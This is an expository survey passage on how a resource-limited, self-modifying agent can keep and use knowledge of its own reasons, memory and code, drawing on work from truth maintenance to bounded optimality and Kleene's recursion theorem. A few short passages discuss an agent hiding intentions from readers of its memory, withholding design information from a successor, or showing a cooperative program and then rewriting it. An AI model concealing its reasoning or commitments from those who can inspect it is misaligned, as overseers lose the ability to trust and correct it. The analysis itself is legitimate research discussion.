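Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s built programs that recorded reasons while running. The best known was the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle published in 1979, which he later preferred to call a reason maintenance system. It works alongside a problem solver, which draws the inferences. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes each recorded reason as a triple (*I*, *O*, *c*). The system holds the conclusion *c* if it holds every belief in the list *I* and none in the list *O*.

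In the van program, *I* could contain "there are roadworks on the bridge", *O* could contain "the roadworks have ended", and *c* could be "avoid the bridge". When news arrives that the roadworks have ended, the program withdraws the rule and any conclusions that rested on it alone. If the program has also recorded school traffic as a reason for the rule, the rule stays. Every belief must have a non-circular chain of support, so the program can always explain a belief by tracing that chain back to its starting assumptions.

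A complete set of reasons does not always determine what the program believes. Suppose one reason supports *A* as long as the program doesn't believe *B*, and another supports *B* as long as it doesn't believe *A*. The program may then believe either one, and the reasons do not show which. An agent that archives its reasons therefore also needs a record of its state.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected in 1990 that keeping such records is not worth the effort. He wrote that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" and that people seldom have to withdraw a justification anyway. Psychological experiments seemed to support him by showing that people rarely remember why they believe something and often keep believing it after the original evidence has been discredited. He preferred to rank beliefs by how firmly the agent holds them and to give up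 the weakest when beliefs conflict.

Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not estimated how much work keeping the reasons would take. If no reason depends on the absence of a belief, updating takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs that appear in the reasons, and usually much less. If some reasons depend on absences, updating can take exponential time in typical systems. But revising beliefs by rank can also take exponential time, even if the ranking never changes. And if the ranking contained all the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date would take about as much work as keeping the reasons.

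Doyle refutes the claim that ranking beliefs gives an agent the same self-knowledge with fewer resources, but he does not show that keeping reasons takes few resources compared with keeping neither reasons nor a ranking. Gärdenfors's point about the benefits of keeping reasons also depends on the agent. Justifications may rarely fail in everyday life, but an agent that adopts a wider class of models can undermine many of its old ones at once. Doyle also notes that a program can record reasons without always acting on them. A system he designed with Michael Wellman in 1990 uses them to revise beliefs only when convenient.

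Computing every possible explanation in advance takes much more computation than recording reasons. Doyle's program works with one set of beliefs at a time. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents a version that attaches to each conclusion every minimal set of assumptions that would support it, so that a problem solver can switch between assumptions without redoing its work. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of *n* assumptions, or about a million for 20.

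Suppose the van will be late if at least 10 of 20 roads are blocked. A program can determine whether it will be late by counting the blocked roads, which takes 300 simple recorded inferences. But any 10 blocked roads are enough, so the complete list of smallest explanations has 184,756 entries. Provan (1988) found that such growth extends beyond counting problems. For almost all Boolean expressions, the work of finding all the smallest explanations grows exponentially with the number of assumptions, even where finding one consistent assignment takes only linear time.

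An agent seldom needs the complete list of explanations. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* describes an algorithm that uses a cost function to decide which explanations to pursue. The space it searches grows only polynomially with the number of assumptions, even if the complete list would be exponentially long. An agent can therefore find a true and useful explanation in cases where it lacks the resources to find all of them.

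### When remembering slows the agent down

Soar, an architecture for general intelligence that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, turns its reasoning into rules. When its existing rules don't determine what to do next, Soar opens a subproblem and searches for an answer. It then traces which facts about the original situation the answer depended on, and creates a new rule, called a chunk, with those facts as conditions and the answer as the action. When the same facts come up again, Soar applies the rule and skips the search. The rule does not contain the search that produced it, so it is an abstraction in the sense of premise 3.

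One might expect a program with more such rules to be faster, but a program has to check whether a rule applies before it can use it. Steven Minton, who worked on a planning system called PRODIGY, showed in 1988 that rules learned from explanations can slow a system down. He measured a rule's value as

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking

For example, a rule might take 3 milliseconds to check and save 200 milliseconds when it applies, but apply in only one situation out of a hundred. It would then save an average of 2 milliseconds per check, so the program would be faster without it. PRODIGY therefore estimated how much time each rule saved and how much it took to check, and discarded rules that took more time than they saved.

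Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom reported a similar problem in Soar in 1990. Chunks reduced the number of steps it took to solve a problem, but they sometimes made the total running time much longer, because checking even one of these rules can require Soar to try a huge number of ways to match the rule's conditions to the contents of memory. They solved this by restricting the language in which Soar could express conditions, which limited the matching any rule could need. The restricted language is less expressive, so the system may need several specific rules where one general rule would have done.

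These results concern knowledge that a program consults at every decision. An archive of reasons need not slow the agent down in this way, because the agent can consult it only when a question arises. But then an outdated rule stays in force until someone asks about it, whereas Doyle's system would withdraw the rule as soon as the reason for it failed. An agent can choose between these arrangements for each rule, and keep active checks only where an outdated rule would do serious harm.

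A later version of Soar added a way for a programmer to inspect how the system learned a rule, including which earlier rules fired and where each condition came from. The programmer has to switch on the recording before Soar learns the rule, because the rule alone doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the explanation. Soar can therefore keep both the fast rule and its explanation, but doing so requires extra memory and some foresight about which explanations will matter.

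### Old records in new concepts

An agent writes its records in the concepts it has at the time, and a later rewrite may replace those concepts. De Blanc (2011) studies this problem for goals in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the agent's model of what the world contains. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer clear what the goal requires.

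De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old goal. The translation *φ* gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state, and a second map translates in the other direction. An algorithm looks for the pair of maps with which each model best simulates the other. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. The outcome should match the first model's own prediction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The algorithm measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

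In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of the algorithm matched each end of the new corridor to the corresponding end of the old one, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The agent therefore still aims for the right end, as most people would expect.

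The translation preserves the goal better than the details. De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is roughly true for the old corridor, where each inner cell comes back as itself about 85% of the time. But the new middle cell comes back as itself only about 28% of the time, and otherwise almost always as one of its neighbours. He also calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

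Old records have the same problem if they use the old concepts. Suppose the agent's archive has the entry "I was in the third cell". According to de Blanc's maps, this corresponds to the fourth cell of the new corridor with a probability of about 72%, and to the third with about 28%. A log of raw sensor readings and moves needs no translation, because the possible sequences of readings do not change with the model. The agent could even have found the mistake from such a log, since walking end to end takes four moves in a five-cell corridor and three in a four-cell one. But de Blanc assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and he leaves open what to do if someone replaces them.

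This problem affects reasons more than observations, because a reason is usually a statement about the agent's concepts. The note "penalty added because junction 14 was congested" means little to a successor whose model has no junctions, only regions with average travel times. The successor could keep the old model with the note and run that model to see what the note implied. But the old model's output would be in the old terms, so the successor would still need a translation to compare that output with its current beliefs.

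Wentworth and Lorell are optimistic about translation in general, because human language works at all and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can interpret. Both facts suggest that different minds tend to arrive at similar concepts. But an agent's private notes about its own design may be harder to translate, because no other mind has needed the same concepts.

### Can the agent trust its own memory?

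Even a complete and readable archive is of little use if something has altered it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study an agent whose memory is part of its environment. In the usual theory, the agent chooses an action, receives an observation and adds both to a perfect record. In their version, the environment supplies the whole memory at every step:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *o*ₜ

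Here *o*ₜ is the environment's output at step *t*, and *m*ₜ₊₁ is everything the agent remembers at the next step. A history is true if it has one entry for each past step and each memory extends the one before. Otherwise it is counterfeit. The agent has unlimited computing power but assumes at first that its memory is genuine.

If the agent always acts by a fixed rule, it can prove that some records of its past are false. It can work out what it would have done at each point in the recorded past, and if the record contains a different action, someone has changed the record.

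But Orseau and Ring also prove that the environment can avoid this check indefinitely. For example, it can let the agent's memory grow by ten entries, cut off the last five, change the most recent remaining observation, and start again. The record looks consistent because the agent did choose every remaining action based on the observations before it. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the memory about 100 times, and the agent remembers only about half of its life.

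A reliable clock would expose this trick, because the record would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that a clock is not enough for agents that maximize reward or the accuracy of their predictions. In some environments these agents become predictable, and the environment can then write false histories with the right length and actions. An agent that seeks only knowledge should be harder to fool, since no environment can keep predicting its actions. They argue that only finitely many forgeries could escape its notice, but caution that some systematic rewriting of the record might still succeed.

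Random behaviour can also help by keeping an agent from repeating itself. In one of their environments, the agent's memory is reset to the same content until it earns a reward, and it can earn one only by acting differently from how it acted at the second step. An agent that always responds to the same memory in the same way never earns the reward. With two possible actions, an agent that flips a coin earns it half the time.

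This is a real conflict between capability and self-knowledge, though a narrow one. In that environment, every deterministic agent does worse than the coin-flipper. But a random agent cannot check its history by working out what it must have done, and Orseau and Ring leave open how else it could. Saving its random numbers would not help, because the environment could change those too.

An agent that doubts its memory faces a harder problem, because it doesn't know how many steps it has taken. Orseau and Ring propose that it consider every computable environment, every possible time and every sequence of actions that could have produced its present memory, and assign more probability to simpler environments and earlier times. They suspect there may be no perfect way to set these probabilities.

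Self-modification weakens the one check that works, which is testing whether the agent chose its past actions. Orseau and Ring assume that the agent's code stays the same, and note that if the code could change, the agent could no longer run this test, because it may have been a different program when it acted. An archive of old versions would solve this only if the agent could trust the archive.

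Most agents are in a better position than this because their environment does not control all of their memory. An agent can apply a cryptographic hash function to its archive. The function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to alter the file without changing the fingerprint. If the agent keeps the fingerprint in a small protected store, it can detect later tampering with any part of the archive, but it needs a second copy of the archive to repair the damage.

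The agent must also protect the code that compares the fingerprints, even from its own rewrites. Schaul argues that any fixed part limits an agent's performance in the long run. That argument applies to this code too, but a short comparison routine is a very small part to leave fixed.

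## How should a limited agent divide its resources between acting and knowing itself?

An agent with a complete archive still has to decide how much time to spend reading it. While the van program works out why it avoids the bridge, it isn't planning the next trip. Theories of bounded rationality describe how a limited agent should use its resources. Most concern only acting, but they also apply to dividing time between acting and reading the archive.

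### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four standards a designer might set for an agent. Utility here is a number measuring how good an outcome is.

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
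- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the best action when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- A metalevel rational agent carries out the best possible sequence of computations for each decision. But finding that sequence also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

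In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that can run on *M*

where *M* is the machine, **E** is the set of environments the agent may meet, with their probabilities, and *V* is the expected utility. Some program always meets this standard, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. The standard also avoids an obvious regress. An agent that calculated before every decision how much to examine itself would use up time on the calculation. Bounded optimality rates whole programs, and every program already divides the machine's time in some way.

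In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three rules for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent must act at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and earns nothing if no rule has finished. The 5-second rule finishes in time in half of cases, so it is worth 0.25, which no other sequence of rules can beat. The 7-second rule is worth 0.21 because it finishes in time in 30% of cases. If the agent spent the first second inspecting its own code, its best possible expected reward would fall to 0.20. To make up for this, the inspection would have to raise the reward from the 5-second rule from 0.5 to 0.625.

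The definition doesn't require the best program to be intelligible. Russell and Subramanian expect the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane", and they agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best decision procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating". If two programs act identically, they are equally good by this standard, even if only one can explain itself. If explaining takes time away from acting, the program that can't explain itself is better.

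The definition also leaves open who finds the best program. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a learning agent whose program is too small for its environment may never settle on one design, and will have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". Such an agent must choose its own rewrites, so knowing its own design may help it perform better.

A weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, allows more self-inspection. A program meets it if, once the environment is complex enough, the program does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine. An otherwise optimal agent that spent three quarters of its time on self-inspection could still meet this standard, because a machine four times as fast would make up for the lost time. It would fail if that share approached 100% as environments became more complex. On a fixed machine,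 the agent would still have less time for acting.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies bounded optimality to people. It specifies the problem a mind has to solve and the limits on its computing, then derives the strategy that works best within those limits. By this standard, some apparent errors of judgement are sensible shortcuts, such as taking the first option that is good enough.

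Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, warns that assuming optimality is useful for building models but is not evidence that people are optimal. So the fact that people know little about their own reasons does not show that knowing more would be a poor use of effort. Lieder and Griffiths also treat the limits on a mind as fixed, and note that the analysis may have to be redone if those limits change a lot. A self-modifying agent can change its own limits, so the best division of resources for the agent may be wrong for its successor.

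### Putting a price on information

To decide how an agent should divide its resources between acting and knowing itself, we need a way to compare how much each uses. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) use a single measure, the amount of information an agent needs to move from its default behaviour to its final choice. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* by default, and *p*(*a*|*s*) the probability that it does so after taking account of the state *s*.

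The measure follows from three assumptions: the resources needed to narrow down the possibilities depend only on the probability of the result, a less probable result takes more, and narrowing down in two steps takes the same amount as doing it in one. The probabilities of successive steps multiply while the resources add, so the amount needed must be proportional to the logarithm of the probability. For example, picking one of eight equally likely roads takes 3 bits, whether the agent picks it at once or halves the options three times.

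The agent then maximizes expected utility minus the cost of information:

Σ *p*(*a*|*s*)*U*(*s*,*a*) − (1/*β*) Σ *p*(*a*|*s*) ln[*p*(*a*|*s*)/*p*(*a*)]

Both sums run over the actions. The natural logarithm measures information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and 1/*β* is the price of a nat in units of utility. To find the best *p*(*a*|*s*), define a distribution

*q*(*a*|*s*) = *p*(*a*) exp(*βU*(*s*,*a*))/*Z*(*s*)

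where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for *U* and substituting the result turns the agent's objective into

(1/*β*) ln *Z*(*s*) − (1/*β*) Σ *p*(*a*|*s*) ln[*p*(*a*|*s*)/*q*(*a*|*s*)]

The agent's choice affects only the second term. Its sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p* and *q*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best choice is therefore *p*(*a*|*s*) = *q*(*a*|*s*), or

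*p*(*a*|*s*) ∝ *p*(*a*) exp(*βU*(*s*,*a*))

Suppose there are two equally likely states and two actions, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. If its default is to pick each action half the time, it chooses correctly with probability *e*ᵝ/(*e*ᵝ + 1).

| *β* | Accuracy | Information per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
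| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 bits |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1 bit |

At *β* = 2, an agent with 88% accuracy scores 0.72 after a deduction for the information it uses. Perfect accuracy would score only 0.65, and guessing 0.50. Raising accuracy from 88% to 100% would take more information than raising it from 50% to 88%.

A decision can be hard even when this measure is small. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit, but finding it may take an enormous search. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, link information to time by describing an agent that draws actions at random from its default behaviour and accepts or rejects each one according to its utility. If the choice uses *I* nats, the agent needs at least *e*ᴵ draws on average. At *β* = 2, the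 example above takes about 1.8 draws, and the lower limit is about 1.4. The formula doesn't include the time the agent takes to calculate the utility of each draw.

### How abstractions arise from the price

Genewein and colleagues also let the agent choose its default behaviour. The best default is the agent's average behaviour across all states, and the average information per choice is then the mutual information between states and actions. An algorithm can find the solution by computing *p*(*a*|*s*) from the current default, averaging it over states to get a new default, and repeating. An agent that responds in the same way to many states uses little information, so a heavy penalty on information use pushes it to treat states alike.

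Their first example is a program that recommends products based on what a customer has bought. Recommending the ideal product, such as a sleeve for a laptop buyer, is worth 3 units of utility. Recommending the best seller in the same category, here computers, is worth 2.2, and the best seller in the wider category of electronics 1.6.

If the 13 possible purchases are equally common, the program needs about 1 bit to pick the right wide category, about 2 bits for the narrow category and 3.7 bits for the exact product. Going from the wide category to the narrow one adds 0.6 units of utility and takes about 1 more bit, while going from the narrow category to the exact product adds 0.8 units and takes 1.7 more bits. At *β* = 1.3, the program recommended the category's best seller for most purchases. As Genewein and colleagues raised *β*, the program's recommendations became more specific in sudden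 jumps.

The result supports premise 2, that high capability in a rich environment requires abstraction, because it shows that grouping can be the best use of limited information. The researchers had put the category best sellers on the list of possible actions, so the program chose between levels of abstraction but did not invent them.

Their second example adds a stage of perception, in which an animal senses the size of other animals and then hunts or flees. With about 2 bits for perception, the best sensor tells small prey of different sizes apart, because different hunting methods suit them. It also separates medium-sized prey from large predators, but not one predator from another, since the animal should flee from all of them. A sensor that used the same 2 bits to simply measure size with some noise led to worse decisions. When choosing an action carried a larger penalty, the best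 sensor distinguished only predators from prey. No later stage can recover a distinction that the sensor has dropped, by the data processing inequality.

The same reasoning applies to facts about the agent itself. The van program needs its battery level to plan today's route, so it should keep it in working memory. The reason for the bridge rule, whether roadworks or school traffic, doesn't affect today's route, so a program that plans one day at a time should drop it. A program that plans for the whole year should keep it, because only the roadworks will end. An optimal agent with a short horizon is therefore likely to know its present state much better than its history or its reasons.

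### Two streams and one bit

Rate-distortion theory makes it possible to calculate a frontier between acting and self-knowledge. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, use it to study conflicts between tasks. The theory gives the smallest average error *D* that an agent can achieve if its summary keeps at most *R* bits of information about the original. For a stream of fair bits, where *D* is the fraction the agent gets wrong, the standard result is

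*R* = 1 − *h*(*D*)

where *h*(*D*) is the entropy of a coin flip that lands heads with probability *D*.

Suppose an agent receives two independent fair bits at every step. The first determines which action is right. The second records something about the agent's past, such as whether it made its last decision by rule or by search. The agent can keep only 1 bit per step in total. The table gives the best accuracy it can achieve in the limit of long blocks.

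| Bits for the task | Bits for the past | Accuracy on the task | Accuracy about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 98.7% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 96% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 89% | 89% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

An agent can keep half a bit per step because it can summarize many steps together. If it replaces three bits with their majority value, it uses a third of a bit per step and is right 75% of the time. If it keeps one of the three bits and guesses the other two, it is right only 67% of the time. Longer blocks allow better codes. An agent that has to summarize each step separately can average no more than 75% across the two streams. An agent can usually wait before it summarizes its past, but it may have to act on the task bit at once.

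Neither stream can gain without the other losing, but an agent that has put all its capacity into the task can gain a lot of self-knowledge by giving up a little performance. Moving a tenth of its capacity to the past lowers its accuracy on the task by 1.3 percentage points and raises its accuracy about the past by 18 points. Even if an owner valued accuracy on the task nine times as much as accuracy about the past, the best split would give the past about 5% of the capacity. The agent would then be right about 99.4% of the time on the task and 64% of the time about its past.

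If the two streams are identical, there is no trade-off, since the agent can use the same bit to answer both questions. Turner and colleagues describe a similar contrast between tasks. If two rewards lie to the right of an agent, it can collect both by always moving right. If they lie on opposite sides, it has to know when to turn, which takes 1 bit. With less capacity, it must favour one reward at the expense of the other.

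They also ran simulations on a 3-by-3 grid, where the goal appeared in one of two places. If both places were equally easy to exploit, an agent with too little capacity hedged between them. If one was closer to the start, the agent specialized in it, more strongly when the goal appeared there more often. A van program that makes thousands of trips for each question the depot manager asks about its history would probably specialize in making trips rather than answering questions.

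### When is there a strict trade-off?

Let *B* be the agent's total resources and *r* the part it spends on knowing itself. Its capability is some function *C*(*r*) = *G*(*B* − *r*, *r*), because it acts with what is left but may also act better for what it knows. The trade-off is strict wherever a higher *r* lowers *C*. That requires three conditions:

1. The budget binds, meaning that the agent could act better with more resources.
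2. Self-knowledge uses some of the same budget.
3. The self-knowledge does not improve performance by enough to make up for the resources it takes.

With 2 bits per step, the agent in the two-stream example would get both streams right, so the first condition would fail. The second condition can fail if self-knowledge uses a spare resource. An archive on a separate disk takes no space in working memory, although writing and reading it take time. An agent also needs computing time to predict its own future choices.

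The last condition is the hardest to establish, because *C* may rise with *r* at first and then fall. In that case the most capable agent has some self-knowledge, and the trade-off begins only beyond that amount. Zhang and colleagues' conjecture of an introspection threshold implies the same.

*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes a single framework for studying such choices. The agent is rewarded for improving its predictions and penalized separately for its use of observation, action, computation and memory. Csaky predicts that an agent that adjusts its resource use from moment to moment will do better than one that follows a fixed schedule with the same total resources. If it does no better than a well-tuned schedule, the effort of managing those resources has probably used up the gains. The paper is a working draft and reports no experiments.

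### Self-knowledge that pays for itself

Self-knowledge can help an agent find faults. Suppose a program has a rule that sends a van around a bridge during roadworks. If the van makes ten trips a day and the detour adds four minutes to each, keeping the rule after the roadworks end wastes 40 minutes a day. A dated note recording the reason for the rule takes up a few dozen bytes and lets the program determine when to retest it. Without the note, the program would have to retest all its rules periodically or keep sending the van on the detour.

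Self-knowledge can also help an agent choose modifications. Suppose a planner spends 80% of its running time in one routine and 5% in another. Doubling the speed of the first would cut its total running time by 40%, while doubling the speed of the second would cut it by only 2.5%. An agent that has measured where its time goes can therefore pick the rewrite that saves more time. PRODIGY did something similar when it timed its learned rules.

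In a draft, Csaky suggests that messages an agent writes to itself may improve its performance on long or complicated tasks if their length is limited. Csaky adds that it would count against this idea if the messages became redundant, or if an agent without them did as well using the same computing power.

All these examples concern selected facts, such as a date or a running time. They give an agent a reason to know those facts, but they don't show that complete self-transparency would be worth the resources it requires.

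### Cooperation between programs that read each other

Self-knowledge may also be valuable because of how other agents respond to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so if two rational players meet only once, both defect and each gets 1.

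In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program is "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved more generally that such programs can support any achievable outcome in which all players get at least what they could guarantee alone.

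This large benefit requires very little self-knowledge. The program needs access to its own text, but not to its state, its history or the reasons for its design. Most of the benefit comes from others being able to read the program.

Self-modification makes the arrangement fragile. If one player's program renames a variable in its own code, the texts no longer match and both players get 1, even though the program behaves as before. Tennenholtz assumes that the program a player submits is the one that runs. A self-modifying agent could display a cooperative program and then rewrite it before moving, so the other player needs assurance that the code will stay fixed until the agent moves.

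An agent can also benefit from being unable to keep track of its own history, because limited memory can produce cooperation. If two players with unlimited memory play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, both have reason to defect in the last round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian report a theorem by Abraham Neyman that changes this result for finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. If the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate. The limit matters because a machine with fewer than 100 states, for example, can't count to 100, so if its partner always cooperates, it can't cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect in round 100.

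### When is an agent better off not knowing?

A single agent with consistent goals cannot lose by receiving free information, because it can always ignore it. This is no longer true if the agent's goals will change. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) shows that a person who gives extra weight to immediate rewards may sensibly refuse free information.

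Suppose a person can indulge tomorrow in something that brings 10 units of pleasure at once and either 14 or 30 units of harm later, with equal probability. Today the person gives full weight to both pleasure and harm, so indulging looks like a mistake either way. But tomorrow the person will count the later harm at only half its value. Without further information, the expected harm of 22 will count as 11, which exceeds the pleasure, so the person will abstain. Someone who has learned that the harm is 14 will count it as 7 and indulge, for a loss of 4 by today's standards. The harm is 14 half the time, so learning the truth leads to an expected loss of 2.

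A self-modifying agent could face the same problem if its successor has different goals. It might then do better to withhold information, including about its own design, that the successor would use against the agent's present goals. An agent whose goals stay the same doesn't have this reason to withhold information.

The online essay *the friendly telepath problems* gives a different argument, based on relations between people who can partly read each other's intentions. Being readable helps people coordinate, but a signal is informative only if the sender can't change it at will. If people could switch fear on and off, for example, "I'm scared" would tell a listener less. The essay claims that people who don't know why they behave predictably can't systematically change that behaviour, so others can trust them to keep their commitments.

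The essay separates opacity to others, opacity to oneself and "opacity to will", which means being unable to rewrite one's motives on demand. This separation weakens its main argument, because trust requires only that an agent be unable or unwilling to change its commitment. Not knowing the reasons for the commitment is one way to ensure this, and it may be a common one in people. But a program could store a commitment in read-only memory, where it could inspect the rule and the reasons for it but change neither. An agent might also keep a commitment because it understands that breaking it would do more harm in the long run, although others can rely on this only while that remains true.

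An agent has a stronger reason to hide things from itself when a hostile party can read its memory. The essay builds on an earlier one by Valentine, who argues that a mind may hide its intentions from itself when someone else can detect and punish them. Suppose the van program negotiates a parking fee with another program that can read its memory. If the van program has stored the highest fee it would pay, the other program will ask for exactly that amount. The van program may therefore do better to wait for an offer before working out that figure, unless it can encrypt that part of its memory.

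## Can an agent contain a complete model of itself?

A program can contain a recipe for reconstructing its own text, so a complete self-model need not lead to an infinite regress. The regress arises only if the model has to be a copy. A complete map of a city, lying on a table in that city, would have to show the table and the map, and the small map drawn on it would have to show a still smaller one, without end. An agent that had to contain a complete copy of itself would face the same regress, because the copy would be part of the agent.

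### How a program obtains its own text

The following instruction is a recipe of this kind:

> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction, including the quoted part. A quine in the programming language Python uses the same trick:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
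print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second line fills the template with a quoted copy of itself and prints the result, which is the program. A program can also do other things with its text. This one prints 50, the number of characters in its own two lines, including the line break:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved that this always works. By his second recursion theorem, if a program *p* takes a program text and some data *d*, there is a program *e* that does with *d* whatever *p* would do with *e*'s own text and *d*:

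*e*(*d*) = *p*(*e*, *d*)

To construct *e*, we first write a program *D* that takes a text *x* and data *d*, builds the text "run *x* with *x* as its first input", and passes that text and *d* to *p*. We then define *e* as the program "run *D* with *D* as its first input". When *e* runs, *D* builds exactly the text of *e* and passes it to *p*.

*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that the theorem holds even for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computers with no built-in recursion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives both the quine and John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine from it. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses Kleene's idea to build a set of tiles whose large blocks fit together by the same rules as the single tiles, somewhat like the map that contains itself.

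The theorem also applies to AI systems. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats an agent as any file that a computer can run, such as a trained model with the code that runs it. Any such file is a finite string, so it counts as a program text.

The recursion theorem implies that for any computable rule *f* that rewrites programs, some program behaves the same after the rewrite as before. This program obtains its own text, applies *f* to it and runs the result. So no computable rule for self-modification can improve the behaviour of every program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* uses the theorem to construct adversarial cases for its impossibility proofs.

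In practice, a program that needs its source code usually reads it from a file. The theorem shows that complete knowledge of one's own code is logically possible.

### Why the text is not the whole agent

An agent's present state also includes everything in its memory. Suppose the agent has *N* bits of memory and uses *k* < *N* of them to model its state. The model can take only 2ᵏ values, while the agent has 2ᴺ possible states, so the model cannot distinguish them all. Adding memory doesn't remove the problem, because the new memory is also part of the agent.

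The agent can avoid the limit by never entering most of its states. If it keeps the second half of its memory as an exact copy of the first, either half determines the whole. But then an 8-bit agent can store only as much as a 4-bit agent that keeps no copy.

An agent rarely needs its whole state at once, though. It can look up any part of its memory when a question arises, or save a snapshot to disk and study it piece by piece. The snapshot describes a past state, which is what the agent needs to explain a past decision.

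### What the text does not reveal

An agent with a full copy of its own code still has to work out what that code does. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A behavioural property depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. "Never sends the van over the bridge" is a behavioural property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not.

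The recursion theorem gives a short proof that no checker can always determine whether a program ever uses the bridge. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the checker on it and does the opposite of what the checker reports, sending the van over the bridge if the report is "never uses the bridge" and avoiding the bridge otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

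Rice's theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but anyone can see that a program consisting only of "turn left" never uses the bridge. An agent asking about its present code is also asking about one program, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from finding the answer. The theorem matters more when the agent has to judge many possible rewrites.

Questions about what a program does within a time limit are also decidable. An agent can find out whether a program will return an answer within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps.

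Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with *N* bits of memory and no new input must repeat a state within 2ᴺ steps, so a large enough computer could simulate it until it repeats and determine everything it will ever do. However, a machine with only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Exhaustively checking a real machine is therefore possible in principle but usually far too slow.

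### Predicting one's own choice

Suppose the van program predicts whether it will turn left or right at the next junction, and reads the prediction before it turns. It can respond in four ways:

| Rule for turning | Correct prediction |
|---|---|
| Always turn left | Left |
| Always turn right | Right |
| Follow the prediction | Either one |
| Do the opposite of the prediction | None |

Only the last rule makes a correct prediction impossible. Even then, an outside observer could predict the turn if they kept the forecast secret. Lloyd (2013) gives an everyday example in *A Turing test for free will*. He used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and feel free to order anything, but his wife knew he would have the half plate of chile rellenos.

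Lloyd adapts Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. He shows that no algorithm can determine, for every decision-maker and every question, whether the decision-maker will reach a decision and what that decision will be. Many decisions remain predictable, and prediction methods can keep improving, but each method must sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

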